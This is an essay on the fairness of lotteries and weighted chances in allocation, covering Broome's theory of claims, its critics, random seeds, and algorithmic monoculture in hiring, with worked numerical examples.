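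If planners may count any feature of the process as part of the outcome, they can make almost any pattern of choices fit the independence axiom, so the axiom no longer rules out much. Expected utility theory also normally requires a ranking of every combination of outcomes and probabilities. Once outcomes include the process, some of those combinations are impossible, such as "Ann is certain to win a fair toss." Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, accept that outcomes need careful description but point out that this leaves open how to describe them without contradiction.

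The redescription is still useful for software because a designer who wants fair chances to count can make the program's objective depend on the selection probabilities as well as the final allocation.

### An impossibility result

Fudenberg and Levine (2010), in *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, show that the conflict with independence doesn't depend on exact ties. Suppose Carla is dividing money with Dan, and she would rather keep $8 and give him $5 than have $7 each. Now suppose she must choose between these divisions before a coin toss. On heads, she gets $1,000 and Dan gets nothing. On tails, they get the division she chose. Since heads is so bad for Dan, she may now prefer $7 each. Independence rules out this change because the result on heads is the same whichever division she chooses.

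Five leading formulas that economists use to describe people's concern for fairness all score final divisions of money. Someone who maximizes the expected value of any of these formulas cannot have preferences like Carla's. A designer could instead apply a formula to each person's expected income. This can account for fair chances, but it creates a conflict with fairness ex post, that is, in the final division.

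Suppose Carla likes to share Dan's fate, so she would rather they both win on the same side of a coin than on opposite sides. Suppose also that her ranking of her own gambles never depends on which gamble Dan holds. These two assumptions contradict each other as long as it makes no difference which side of the coin is called heads. When Dan wins on heads, Carla wants to win on heads too. Since Dan's gamble can't affect her ranking, she must still want to win on heads when he wins on tails, even though their fates would then be opposite.

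Fudenberg and Levine add that fairly simple variants of the existing formulas can reflect both kinds of fairness. Such a formula can't be an expected utility, and it has to let one person's attitude to a gamble depend on what happens to others.

### Two ways to value chances

Bradley and Stefánsson ask how much a half chance of the kidney must be worth for the coin toss to be better than giving the kidney to Ann. Suppose the kidney is worth 1 to each patient. In expected utility theory, each patient's half chance is worth 0.5, so the toss is worth 1 in total, the same as giving the kidney to Ann. Some rival theories build in a dislike of risk. If people weigh a probability $p$ as $p^2$, each half chance is worth only 0.25, the toss is worth 0.5, and a planner who wants to do the most good should avoid it.

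A planner who dislikes inequality might choose the toss anyway. Suppose the prize is $100, and let $c$ be the certain payment that each person finds exactly as good as a half chance of winning it. Let $e$ be the amount such that the planner finds giving $e$ to both people exactly as good as giving $100 to one and nothing to the other. The toss is better exactly when

$$c > e$$

Risk-neutral people have a $c$ of $50. If the planner's $e$ is $40, the toss is better, but it is worse if both people dislike risk enough to lower $c$ to $35.

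Bradley and Stefánsson propose that chances are themselves goods and, like most goods, have diminishing marginal value, so going from no chance to a half chance adds more than going from a half chance to certainty. If a half chance is worth 0.6 and certainty is worth 1, tossing a coin between two people gives them chances worth 1.2 in total, compared with 1 for giving the good to either of them outright. Their evidence is the Ellsberg paradox, in which many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture. Suppose the second urn is equally likely to be all red or all black. A bet on red then gives either a certain win, worth 1, or no chance, worth 0. The average is 0.5, which is less than the 0.6 from the urn with known odds.

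But some people may not value chances in this way. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that having a chance is good for people whether or not they want it. This protects the theory but weakens its link to the evidence, which is about what people prefer. They also accept the awkward implication that if chances are worth different amounts to different people, an unequal lottery may do the most good even when both patients would benefit equally from the kidney, and sometimes the bolder person should get the better odds. A planner who can't measure such differences has a practical reason to keep the odds equal.

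Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI agents, gives up independence in another way. In a series of essays that *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* rebuilds from simpler pieces, Garrabrant compares options by the geometric mean of people's expected utilities. For two people, this is the square root of the product. If Ann's chance of the kidney is $p$ and Bob's is $1-p$, their expected utilities always add up to 1, but the geometric mean is

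$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

This is 0 if either person is certain to get the kidney, and it peaks at 0.5 when $p$ is one half.

Garrabrant's main example is a married couple choosing a city. Suppose Atlanta is worth 4 to the wife and 1 to the husband, Boston is worth 1 to her and 6 to him, and California is worth 1 to her and 10 to him. Between Atlanta and Boston alone, they would choose Boston, which has a geometric mean of 2.4, compared with 2.0 for Atlanta. But the husband has an 80% chance of a job in California, and they are deciding where to go if he doesn't get it. Counting the California possibility, the plan with Atlanta as the fallback has a geometric mean of 3.6, and the plan with Boston has 3.0. So they choose Atlanta as the fallback, and they still move there if he doesn't get the job, because he has already had his chance, like the child who lost the toss.

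The geometric mean has a serious drawback for allocation because it doesn't give better odds to people who would gain more. If the kidney were worth twice as much to Ann as to Bob, the best value of $p$ would still be one half, because doubling her utility multiplies the result for every $p$ by the same factor. For the same reason, the rule would give each of the five job applicants a two-in-five chance, however much more some of them would gain from the job. A designer can give people different weights, but then has to decide how much a stronger claim should improve someone's odds.

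### What the loser gets

These theories show how a planner could consistently prefer the coin. They don't explain what good it does Bob if he loses.

In Broome's account, fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. *Treating Broome Fairly* points out that, on this account, giving everyone nothing is perfectly fair if their claims are equal. If patients have equal claims to one kidney, destroying it would therefore be fair, but a terrible waste. A lottery avoids the waste and keeps some of the fairness, because an equal chance gives each patient "a sort of surrogate satisfaction" of their claim. Some unfairness remains, since only one of them gets the kidney.

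The philosopher David Wasserman objected that people can't eat chances. Peter Stone, a political theorist, built on this objection by arguing that if a chance made up for not getting the kidney, the loser should have a better chance than the winner, but nobody can arrange that in advance.

Henning argues in *From Choice to Chance?* that counting the chance as a benefit counts the same thing twice. Suppose a rescuer can save either Bob or another person, and can decide by tossing a coin or by saving whoever's name is already on a piece of paper. If Bob thinks the name is equally likely to be his, he has no reason to give up anything for the coin toss. Now suppose he thinks the paper gives him a 51% chance. It would be odd for him to prefer the coin's 50%, but if the real chance offered by a coin toss had value beyond the odds of rescue, it should be worth accepting some slightly lower odds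 to get it.

This is a strong objection to the idea that chances are an extra benefit to the people who hold them, including Bradley and Stefánsson's version. It is weaker against a planner who cares only about how the odds of rescue are distributed, but that planner still has to explain why a coin is better than the piece of paper if neither person knows whose name is on it.

### Keeping bad reasons out

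Stone argues that a lottery keeps bad reasons, such as racism or favoritism, out of a decision because it uses no reasons at all. Stone calls this the sanitizing effect. A lottery also keeps good reasons out, so Stone recommends it when the bad reasons it would exclude outweigh the good ones. If two claims really are equal, there are no good reasons for the lottery to exclude.

However, someone first has to judge that the claims are equal. Henning points out that a sexist official is unlikely to recognize a man and a woman as equally deserving and only then favor the man. The bias will already have affected the official's view of what they deserve. Similarly, if a hiring model underrates one group of applicants, its scores may keep them out of the pool of tied candidates, and a fair draw within that pool can't help them.

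Henning also argues that keeping bad reasons out of a decision doesn't require giving people equal chances. Suppose an official who doesn't know Ann's and Bob's birthdays rolls a 365-sided die to pick a date, then saves whoever has the next birthday. If Ann's birthday falls a week before Bob's, her chances are far better than his, yet prejudice can't influence the choice. Henning thinks lotteries are permissible but fairness doesn't require them, and a rescuer may even simply pick someone, as people do when they ask a stranger in a crowd for the time.

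That is more plausible for one rescue at sea than for software that makes thousands of decisions. If a program sorts applicants by score and leaves tied applicants in alphabetical order, nobody has acted on a bad reason, but people whose names begin with Z will keep losing ties. Henning agrees that institutions need to watch for such patterns and suggests controlling them directly. To prevent bias between men and women with equal claims, an institution could alternate between them or set a quota. A coin might favor one sex by chance, since in ten tosses one sex would win at least eight times about 11% of the time.

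Alternation works well in Henning's example, where sex is the only difference that could attract prejudice. Real applicants differ in many ways, and an institution can set quotas only for differences it knows about and records. A lottery balances any one trait less exactly, but it favors nobody in the pool for any trait, recorded or not. Fixed alternation also makes the next choice predictable, so an official who controls the order of cases can still help a friend.

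A lottery may also be binding because people agree to it. If two people with equal claims to a car agree to toss a coin for it, the loser no longer has an equal claim. This justifies a draw that applicants have accepted, but Henning doubts it can show that patients who were never asked ought to have accepted one. If they would agree only because they feared even worse odds, they would be consenting under duress.

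### Could the loser have won?

In *Good reasons for losers*, Spiekermann gives a reason to prefer the coin to the name on the paper. Whoever runs a lottery should be able to tell the loser truthfully that they could easily have won. A coin toss passes this test because a slightly different flick of the thumb would have changed the result, and the loser would have been the same person, with the same life and plans, up to the moment of the toss.

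Equal odds aren't enough to justify the result to the loser. Suppose two 50-year-olds need the same good, and an official gives it to whichever of them drew the lower number in a university admissions lottery decades earlier. Neither remembers the numbers, so until the official looks them up, each has an even chance as far as anyone knows. But a different number might have sent the loser to another city, with other friends and another career. The person who could have won would have been quite different from the one now asking for a reason for the decision.

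The philosopher Johann Frick sees no reason to prefer a ticket in a truly random lottery to a scratch card with the same odds, even though the card is already a winner or a loser when it's printed. Fleurbaey makes a similar argument about coins. Using a machine with the winner's name on a hidden label seems no better than giving the kidney to Ann outright, if the planner is impartial. But how a coin lands depends on exactly how someone throws it, so its result is also determined but hidden. Spiekermann replies that anyone could read the label, while nobody could gather enough evidence to predict a good coin toss. In this sense, only the coin gives both people an objective chance, even if the laws of physics determine both results.

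Computers usually draw lots by feeding a seed into a formula that produces a series of random-looking numbers. The same seed and list of applicants always produce the same winners. Whether such a draw passes Spiekermann's test depends on where the seed comes from and when.

Suppose a programmer has written 42 into the code as the permanent seed. Once the list is complete, anyone with the code can work out who will win, so the loser has no objective chance left. Spiekermann doesn't count the possibility of the programmer having written 43, because the loser must have been able to win under the same rule. But the loser's place on the list might have been different. If the program lists people in order of application, the loser might have won by applying a minute later, just as a scratch-card buyer might have won by picking another card, and Spiekermann accepts that the buyer could easily have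 won. If the program lists people by date of birth, the loser couldn't easily have had a different place, so the draw fails.

A seed that someone chose with dice five years ago and kept secret is a harder case. Unlike the university lottery, the seed had no effect on the applicants' lives, so the person who could have won is much like the one who lost. But by the time they applied, the dice had already settled which places on the list would win. Spiekermann thinks losers have grounds for disappointment when they learn that their hopes were already in vain.

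The simplest way to pass is to close the list first and then get a new seed from something nobody can predict, such as a roll of several dice. The formula then applied to the seed is completely predictable, which does no harm because a slightly different roll would have given a different seed and perhaps a different winner. Stone's account supports the same order, since an official who knows the seed while the list is open can put a friend in a winning place. Applicants would still need a way to check that the official used the first roll.

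## Should stronger claims get better odds, or simply win?

Unlike Ann and Bob, real candidates almost never have exactly equal claims, and a model that scores them to several decimal places will seldom produce a tie. If lotteries are fair only between candidates with equal claims, an AI system will hardly ever have a reason to hold one. Segal (2004) likewise argues in *Fair Bias* that lotteries in general would have almost no use if people held them only when claims were exactly equal.

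Broome argued that fairness can call for a lottery even when one claim is stronger than another, with better odds for the stronger claim.

### From claims to odds

Broome first separates claims from other reasons for giving someone a good. One such reason is the benefit to them, which a planner can weigh against benefits to other people. Another is a right, which settles the matter by itself. If Bob has bought a medicine, a doctor may not give it to someone who would gain more from it. A claim is a duty owed to a particular person, so a larger benefit to somebody else doesn't cancel it. But a claim doesn't guarantee that the person gets the good, because others may have claims too.

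Veldhuijzen (2022), in *The Fairness of Lotteries*, retells one of Broome's examples. A group has to send one member on a mission that may be fatal. Everyone would face the same risk of dying, but one member is more likely to complete the mission. Sending her would do the most good, but Broome thinks it would be unfair, because being less talented doesn't give the others a stronger claim to stay behind.

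A score that predicts benefit may therefore be a poor measure of claims. In *Fairness versus doing the most good*, Broome (1994) discusses Oregon's plan for rationing health care, which measured results in years of life adjusted for their quality. By that measure, saving an able-bodied crash victim does more good than saving a disabled one with similar injuries. Broome thought it would still be unfair to deny the disabled person treatment.

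The next premise is that fairness means satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. If Ann worked nine hours on a crop and Bob worked three, she should get three-quarters of it and he should get a quarter. Giving her the whole crop because her claim is stronger would be unfair to him.

Nobody can split a kidney this way, so Broome divides the chances instead, as a surrogate for satisfying the claims themselves. Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*, writes this as a formula. If $S_i$ is the strength of person $i$'s claim, that person's chance of winning is

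$$p_i = \frac{S_i}{\sum_j S_j}$$

If Ann's claim is twice as strong as Bob's, she gets a two-in-three chance and he gets one in three.

Henning objects that a chance is no extra benefit to the person who holds it, which seems to threaten this step. *Treating Broome Fairly* replies that the argument doesn't need chances to be benefits, because setting the odds is itself a way of treating people, separate from handing over the good. A weighted lottery treats claims in proportion to their strength when it sets the odds, but not in the result. It therefore partly meets the demand of fairness, even though it does nothing for the loser's claim.

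Broome supports the conclusion with an example. Two equally hungry people should each have a 50% chance of getting a single can of food. If one of them becomes very slightly less hungry, it seems implausible that fairness should cut that person's chance from 50% to nothing.

### Two lotteries with the same cost

Suppose two patients need the only dose of a medicine, both will die without it, and the strength of each claim is the patient's chance of surviving with it. If those chances are $a$ and $b$, with $a$ the larger, giving the dose to the stronger claimant saves $a$ lives on average. A proportional lottery gives up $a-b$ whenever the weaker claimant wins, so its expected cost in lives is

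$$\frac{b}{a+b}\,(a-b)$$

| Survival chances if treated | Weaker patient's odds of treatment | Loss if the weaker patient wins | Expected cost | Weaker patient's overall chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.0098 | 0.2401 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1250 | 0.0625 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.0098 | 0.0001 |

The first and last lotteries each reduce expected survivals by 0.0098, or about one extra death for every hundred times a hospital holds either one. Few people would object much to the first, but the last seems outrageous.

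The philosopher Brad Hooker objects to weighted lotteries with a similar case. You need a medicine to save your life, and I need it to save my little finger. If a life matters about a thousand times more than a finger, Broome's formula seems to give me roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting the medicine. Hooker thinks it would be completely fair to give it to you without a draw.

The expected loss of life can't by itself explain the outrage at Hooker's example, because a lottery between patients at 0.51 and 0.49 has the same expected loss, and one between patients at 0.75 and 0.25, where the loss is greatest, has almost 13 times as much. One possible reason for the outrage is how little the lottery achieves. It raises the weaker patient's chance of survival from zero to 24% when the patients are at 0.51 and 0.49, but only to one in ten thousand in Hooker's example. Another possible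 reason is how bad the unlucky result would be, since a patient who would almost certainly have lived dies so that someone else can have a nearly useless treatment. Both reasons weaken as the claims get closer, so Hooker's example is a good objection to lotteries between very unequal claims but a weak one to lotteries between similar claims.

The calculation also assumes that a better chance of survival gives a patient a stronger claim. *Treating Broome Fairly* points out that Broome's theory leaves open what people have claims to. If both patients have the same claim to treatment because both will die without it, fairness favors an even coin toss. The toss would reduce expected survivals by 0.01 in the first case and by 0.49 in the last, where the good of saving a life would surely override fairness.

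### How far apart can claims be?

According to *Treating Broome Fairly*, Broome's theory is compatible with Hooker's verdict, because a lottery can have fair odds and an unfair result. If the claims' strengths are 51 to 49, giving the good directly to the stronger claimant takes a 49% chance away from the other, while a win for the weaker claimant would be only slightly unfair. At 90 to 10, the weaker claimant loses only a 10% chance, and a win for them would be much more unfair. Broome recommended lotteries for claims that are equal or roughly equal.

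Van Gils (2019) replies in *The Aggregation Problem for Scanlonian Contractualism* that a much weaker claim winning would be very unfair but is also very unlikely. Van Gils treats the good as 100 units and counts how many more units the winner gets than their claim warrants. If the claims warrant 90 and 10 units, the weaker claimant has a 10% chance of getting 90 units too many, and the stronger has a 90% chance of getting 10 too many. Each possibility contributes 9 units of expected unfairness, so the risk of the weaker claim winning is no special reason for alarm. Van Gils concludes that a weighted lottery is fairer than simply giving the good to the stronger claimant, however far apart the claims are.

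When the claims are 90 to 10, giving the good to the stronger claimant for certain produces 10 units of unfairness in the result, and the lottery produces 18. The lottery adds 8 units and gives the weaker claimant a 10% chance. It adds 0.98 units at both 51 to 49 and 99 to 1, but the weaker claimant's chance is 49% in the first case and 1% in the second.

If a unit and a point count equally, the lottery is always better, as van Gils says. But at 99 to 1, its advantage is so small that anyone who cares even 3% more about results than about chances should give the good to the stronger claimant. The dispute is therefore mostly about very unequal claims, since both approaches favor a lottery by a wide margin for applicants near a cutoff.

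### Putting numbers on claims

James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood object that nobody can calculate the right odds. Suppose a medicine could save Ann's life, Charles's arm or Bryant's finger. Ann's claim is clearly the strongest, and Charles's is stronger than Bryant's, but there seems to be no accurate way to say by how much. Fairness can't require the impossible, they argue, so it can't require a weighted lottery.

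Sharadin answers that the formula needs only the ratio between claims, which is sometimes easy to find. Dividing a divisible good like grain in proportion to claims also requires knowing how strong they are, but nobody thinks the person with the slightly stronger claim should get all the grain. Sharadin compares fairness to Bayes's rule, the formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. People who don't know exactly how confident they are can't follow the rule exactly, but that doesn't make it wrong, and they can still approximate it.

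This defends the theory better than it defends any particular lottery. Choosing the highest score requires only the right ranking, but a weighted lottery also requires the right ratios between scores. If a language model scores two résumés at 60 and 30, proportional odds are two to one. Adding 30 points to every score would preserve the ranking and the gaps between scores, but the odds would fall to three to two. A designer who can't say what a score of zero means has no good reason to prefer either set of odds.

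*Treating Broome Fairly* suggests a way to handle rough comparisons. Suppose someone who might lose an arm should have between a 75% and a 98% chance of winning against someone who might lose a finger. The organizer could draw a number from that range and use it as the odds. But if every number in the range is equally likely, this is the same as a single lottery at 86.5%, so the designer has still chosen exact odds, only less openly.

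Once a designer has usable numbers, a program can reach proportional odds by maximizing a simple objective. Suppose the good is worth $u$ to Ann and $v$ to Bob, and Ann's chance of getting it is $p$. Segal shows that proportional odds maximize the sum of the square roots of their expected utilities:

$$\sqrt{pu} + \sqrt{(1-p)v}$$

Garrabrant's geometric mean gives Ann and Bob even odds whatever $u$ and $v$ are, whereas this rule gives Ann a two-in-three chance if she would gain twice as much as Bob. Segal applies this rule to two patients whose chances of survival with a medicine are 0.50 and 0.25. The first patient is twice as likely to get the medicine and twice as likely to survive with it, and so is four times as likely to survive overall.

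### Chances as a tie-breaker

If everyone agreed on the strength of the claims, the stronger claim might deserve to win outright. Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, accepts that entering a claim in a lottery contributes to fairness, but argues that fairness in the outcome takes strict priority. On this view, a planner should first find the fairest available outcomes and use chance only to choose among them, so if Ann's claim to the kidney is even slightly stronger than Bob's, she should get it.

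Broome objected that if lotteries were right only for exactly equal claims, the slightest difference in strength would outweigh all the fairness a lottery can provide. *Treating Broome Fairly* accepts his argument but acknowledges that the argument assumes a lottery between unequal claims is fair, which is the point in dispute.

Segal argues that weighted odds avoid sudden jumps in people's chances. In an example from the philosopher Frances Kamm, a runaway trolley will kill one person if it goes left and another if it goes right, where it will also destroy some beautiful flowers. Under a rule that tosses a coin only for exact ties, the flowers break the tie, and the person on the left is certain to die. A planner could ignore minor considerations like the flowers, but once they neared the point of being too important to ignore, a tiny addition would still turn even odds into certain death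 for one of the two. Weighted odds change gradually. If destroying the flowers would reduce ten onlookers' well-being by a thousandth each, the square-root rule sends the trolley left with a probability of 50.4%.

On Lazenby's view, an AI system would rarely have reason to use a lottery if every difference in score were a difference in claims. But a company that estimates two applicants' chances of success at 0.70 and 0.68 may expect more from the first without owing that applicant more. Their claims could still be equal, and the gap of 0.02 would then be only a reason of benefit.

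### One person against five

The examples so far have one winner. Suppose instead that rescuers can save either one person or a group of five, and all six have equal claims. The philosopher John Taurek saw no reason to prefer saving more people and proposed tossing a coin. Most people would save the five. A weighted lottery falls between these. The rescuers write all six names on slips of paper, draw one, and save that person along with everyone who can be rescued at the same time.

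| Rule | Chance for the one | Chance for each of the five | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3.00 |
| Draw one of six names | 1/6 | 5/6 | 4.33 |
| Save the five | 0 | 1 | 5.00 |

Saunders defends weighted lotteries for such cases by appealing to fairness and to the principle that we should always take a chance to help someone when doing so makes no one else worse off. Each of the six people has the same influence on the draw, but the five have a better chance because drawing any one of their names saves all five.

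Broome rejects this lottery because no one in the group of five has a stronger claim than the person who is alone, so proportional treatment means equal chances. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) argues that tossing a coin is the only fair procedure here, but that rescuers should save the five anyway because the greater good overrides fairness. So even if a lottery is fair by Broome's standard, it doesn't follow that anyone should hold it.

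Drawing names can also waste a great deal of capacity. Segal imagines a boat with 1,000 seats that can visit only one island. One island has 1,000 people, and 1,000 other islands have one person each. Drawing a name from all 2,000 people would send the boat to the crowded island half the time, and otherwise it would come back with a single passenger. The square-root rule would send it to the crowded island 1,000 times in 1,001.

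### When equal chances are impossible

People can also belong to more than one group. Vong (2020), in *Weighing Up Weighted Lotteries*, calls these overlap cases. Suppose a good can go to only one of four couples: A and B, A and C, D and E, or D and F. All six people have equal claims. A gets the good if either of the first two couples wins, so A's chance is B's chance plus C's chance. These three chances can be equal only if all are zero. The same is true of D, E and F, so all six people can have equal chances only if nobody gets the good.

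Vong would give each couple a one-in-four chance. A and D would then each have a one-in-two chance, and the other four would each have one in four. Hausman (2022), in *Constrained Fairness in Distribution*, notes that this makes the lowest chance as high as possible. B, C, E and F each belong to one couple, so their chances add up to 1 and can't all be above one in four.

Vong's general rule gives each of $n$ people a weight of $1/n$ to divide among the groups they belong to. A group gets more of a person's weight if it has more members who are missing from at least one of that person's other groups, because those members could lose out if the weight went to another group. In the example, B gives the whole 1/6 to the couple AB, while A divides 1/6 evenly between AB and AC. AB's chance is therefore 1/6 + 1/12, or one quarter.

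Hausman objects that the rule's odds can depend on options nobody should choose. Suppose the possible groups are PQ, QR, PQR and RS. PQ and QR are wasteful choices because PQR includes everyone in both, so Vong transfers their chances to PQR. This gives PQR an 11/16 chance and RS a 5/16 chance. But if the organizer deletes PQ and QR before starting, the chances are 2/3 and 1/3. The organizer could therefore improve P's odds slightly by leaving redundant options on the list. Deleting them first would solve this problem, but Hausman thinks it wouldn't show which of several competing formulas is right.

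Vong had criticized a simpler rule, based on an idea of the philosopher Jens Timmermann, that draws names one at a time and saves each person drawn as long as the options allow it. Imagine 1,000 people, of whom rescuers can save the first 500, the last 500 or any two. The simpler rule has a 50.05% chance of saving only two people, which Vong considered clearly unfair. Vong's own rule saves 500 people two-thirds of the time. However, *Absolute Fairness and Weighted Lotteries* (Tank, Wendler and Carstensen-Mainka, 2024) shows that if rescuers can save any three people instead of any two, Vong's rule saves 500 only about a quarter of the time.

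They also show that a lottery giving everyone an equal say can't always favor larger groups. Suppose rescuers can save either any three of four people or two other people. If all six have an equal say, the pair has a one-in-three chance of being chosen. The four possible trios share the remaining two-thirds, so each has a one-in-six chance, half that of the pair. Tank and colleagues propose judging a lottery by the expected number of people it saves, as a fraction of the maximum possible. This lottery scores 89%, so it looks much less wasteful than it does when the pair is compared with a single trio.

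Hausman doubts that any formula can correctly balance equal treatment against satisfying more claims. Suppose a good can go to one of three groups: people numbered 1 to 500, 501 to 1,000, or 2 to 999. Tossing a coin between the first two groups gives everyone an even chance, but choosing the third serves 998 people instead of 500. If the good is a lifesaving medicine, Hausman would give it to the 998, even though persons 1 and 1,000 would have no chance. If the good is a seat at a presidential inauguration, equal treatment may matter more than seating another 498 people.

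## Does one algorithm used by many institutions call for randomness?

The lotteries described so far each involved one organizer making one allocation. Job seekers usually apply to several employers, and many of those employers buy their screening software from the same few vendors. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 60% of the Fortune 100 used algorithms from one vendor, HireVue, as of May 2023. When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or very similar ones, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture. An applicant who scores low with one employer may then score low with all of them.

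### One bad decision, repeated

Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue that the moral problem is the repetition of the same arbitrary decision across many institutions. Suppose a hiring model marks down graduates of a small college because the few in its training data happened to be poor employees. The rule is arbitrary in the sense that it doesn't serve the employer's aims. Creel and Hellman think this gives the rejected graduates no real complaint, because such a complaint would imply that employers owe applicants a duty to pursue the employers' own interests efficiently. An employer can wrong applicants by rejecting them for their race or by breaking a promise about its criteria, but not just by hiring badly.

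But if every employer in an industry uses the model, the same graduates lose access to a whole line of work. Creel and Hellman think a loss that large needs a justification. Employers have some justification if the model is accurate, though perhaps not enough, and none if it is arbitrary.

To correct the errors one by one, an employer would need to know which people it had wrongly rejected, and if it had known that, it wouldn't have rejected them. Making decisions less uniform doesn't require this knowledge. Creel and Hellman would welcome a law to stop one company's algorithms from dominating a sector, but they warn that rival vendors' algorithms may still reject the same people if they are trained on the same data. They therefore also recommend randomizing.

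This argument doesn't depend on Broome's theory of claims. Someone who thinks a single employer may simply hire the highest scorer can still object when every employer uses the same scores.

### Counting people whom everyone rejects

The systemic exclusion rate is the share of people who get a rejection from every decision-maker they apply to. Suppose $n$ people each apply to $m$ employers, and let $o_{ij}$ be 1 if employer $j$ selects person $i$ and 0 otherwise. Then

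$$\text{systemic exclusion rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\prod_{j=1}^{m}\left(1-o_{ij}\right)$$

The product is 1 for someone with $m$ rejections and 0 for everyone else.

Suppose three employers each interview a quarter of the same applicants. If they rank the applicants identically and pick the highest scorers, 75% of applicants get no interview. If each employer runs an independent uniform lottery, the expected share with no interview falls to $0.75^3$, or about 42%. But if all three run the same lottery program on the same list with the same seed, they draw the same winners. Applicants then have one equal chance instead of three, and 75% again get no interview.

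The number of interviews is the same in all three cases. With identical rankings, a quarter of the applicants get three interviews each, while with independent draws fewer than 2% do. Employers could lower the exclusion rate further, to 25%, by making sure nobody got more than one interview, but that would require competitors to divide the applicants among themselves.

A uniform lottery spreads interviews among applicants but gives up much of the benefit of selecting by score. Suppose three employers each have two interview places and use the same scores for five applicants, A to E.

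| Rule at all three employers | Expected successes per employer | Expected share rejected by all three |
|---|---|---|
| Argmax | 1.62 | 60% |
| Partial lottery | 1.60 | 38% |
| Weighted lottery | 1.43 | 24% |
| Uniform lottery | 1.32 | 22% |

The partial lottery lowers each employer's expected successes by about 1% and removes more than a third of the exclusion, but all three employers still reject E.

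Jain and colleagues simulated larger pools in which people's claims followed five distributions, including a bell curve and one with mostly weak claims. Each decision-maker selected a quarter of the pool and saw the claims with a small random error (a standard deviation of 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1). With bell-curve claims and more than two decision-makers, a partial lottery reduced the systemic exclusion rate by more than 20% and lowered expected utility by about 2%. Because the errors were small, the decision-makers nearly agreed. If the errors were large and independent, selecting the highest scores would already spread the places more widely, and a lottery would add less.

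Exclusion can also build up over time. If getting one job strengthens a person's claim to the next, an early rejection makes later ones more likely. Jain and colleagues argue that lotteries help here too, as long as many people start with similar claims and the advantage from early success is large enough.

### Drawing a model instead of a person

An employer can also randomize among equally accurate models, since these disagree about some applicants (a property called model multiplicity). *On Fairness, Diversity and Randomness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, 2017) proposes the random classifier ensemble, in which an institution trains several models and draws one at random for each decision. The paper compares this to how courts assign cases to judges at random. Judges may decide differently, so each case should have the same chance of going to any of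 them.

Creel and Hellman give an example with ten qualified people among 1,000 applicants. One model accepts all the qualified people except Juan, and another accepts all except Alice. Each model makes one mistake, so an employer has no reason to prefer either. If every employer uses the first model, Juan never gets an interview. If three employers each toss a coin between the models, Juan and Alice each have only a one-in-eight chance of being rejected by all three. The coin tosses don't make the employers' decisions less accurate on average, because choosing at random between models gives the average of their accuracies and these two are equally accurate. Adding a weaker model would lower the average.

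However, an ensemble randomizes only where its models disagree. In one of Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' examples, two models each accept half the men and half the women. They accept the same men, but each accepts the women the other rejects. Choosing between the models by coin toss gives every woman a 50% chance of acceptance, while half the men are certain to be accepted and the other half have no chance.

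Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, tested how much equally good models disagree when places are scarce. They first count how many selections would be equally good. Suppose ten people, six of them qualified, compete for five places, and a model picks four qualified people and one unqualified person. The number of selections that do equally well is

$$\binom{6}{4}\binom{4}{1} = 15 \times 4 = 60$$

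With 100 people, 50 of them qualified, and 25 places, there are about $2 \times 10^{19}$ ways to pick 21 qualified people and 4 unqualified ones.

The experiment used semi-synthetic hospital data in 250 simulations, each with 1,000 patients competing for places in a care program. Patients counted as qualified if they would have at least a set number of chronic illnesses the following year. The researchers generated models in four ways: varying the features, resampling the training data, shuffling its order, and slightly altering a neural network's internal weights. They kept every model whose error on held-out data was within 0.01 of the best model's. For each model they kept, they gave the places to the patients with the highest scores.

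Two selections made by the researchers' models typically agreed on about 95% of patients or more, while two drawn at random from all the equally good selections would agree on only about 75%. Altering the weights produced about 1,000 models but only 54 different selections on average. When 32% of patients were qualified and the program had room for 25%, between 10% and 29% of the qualified patients were not selected by any model, depending on how the researchers had generated the models.

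Part of the explanation is that researchers can find only some of the good models, and a model with a low error on past data won't necessarily make a good selection from a new pool. Taking the top scores also rules out any selection that includes someone lower on the list. Finally, the data can disadvantage the same people in every model. Among equally sick patients, Black patients got lower scores than White patients from all the equally good models.

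The 75% benchmark is a slightly unfair standard for the models, though. The researchers could identify the equally good selections only because they knew which patients later turned out to be qualified. A hospital that knew this in advance wouldn't need a model, because it could fill every place with a qualified patient.

Jain, Wang and colleagues also tried a partial lottery that used a single model. It gave three-quarters of the places to the highest scorers and filled the rest by a weighted draw among the next-highest scorers, with two candidates for each remaining place. This usually reduced utility by about 1% or less, and by about 2% in the worst of the main settings. When the program had room for half the patients, two draws gave the same decision for 89% of them, compared with 94% to 99% for the equally good models. When it had room for a quarter, agreement was 94%, and in one of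 those settings the models with different features agreed less, at 92%. The lottery was therefore clearly better than a variety of models at reducing agreement only in the larger program.

### Who bears the cost

Each employer that holds a lottery gives up some expected successes, while the benefit goes to applicants across the whole market. In the five-applicant example, if two employers hold the partial lottery and the third always picks A and B, the expected exclusion rate is 38%, exactly the same as when all three hold it. The third employer's lottery would improve the prospects of C and D, but it would also take away B's guaranteed interview. An employer therefore has a good excuse to leave the lotteries to others. A vendor could build independent draws into its software, but employers who wanted the highest scorers could switch to another vendor.

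Employers may have a selfish reason to avoid uniformity, however. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, describe a model by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan in which two firms each hire one person, using either their own algorithm or a more accurate shared one. Using the shared algorithm can be in each firm's interest whatever the other does, even though the two would hire better people on average if both used their own, since two independent assessments contain more information than one.

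Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg found a stronger effect in a market with many firms whose algorithms are equally accurate and make independent errors. As the number of firms grows, the probability that only the best candidates get jobs approaches 1, provided very large errors are rare enough. A strong candidate needs only one firm's algorithm to give them a high enough score.

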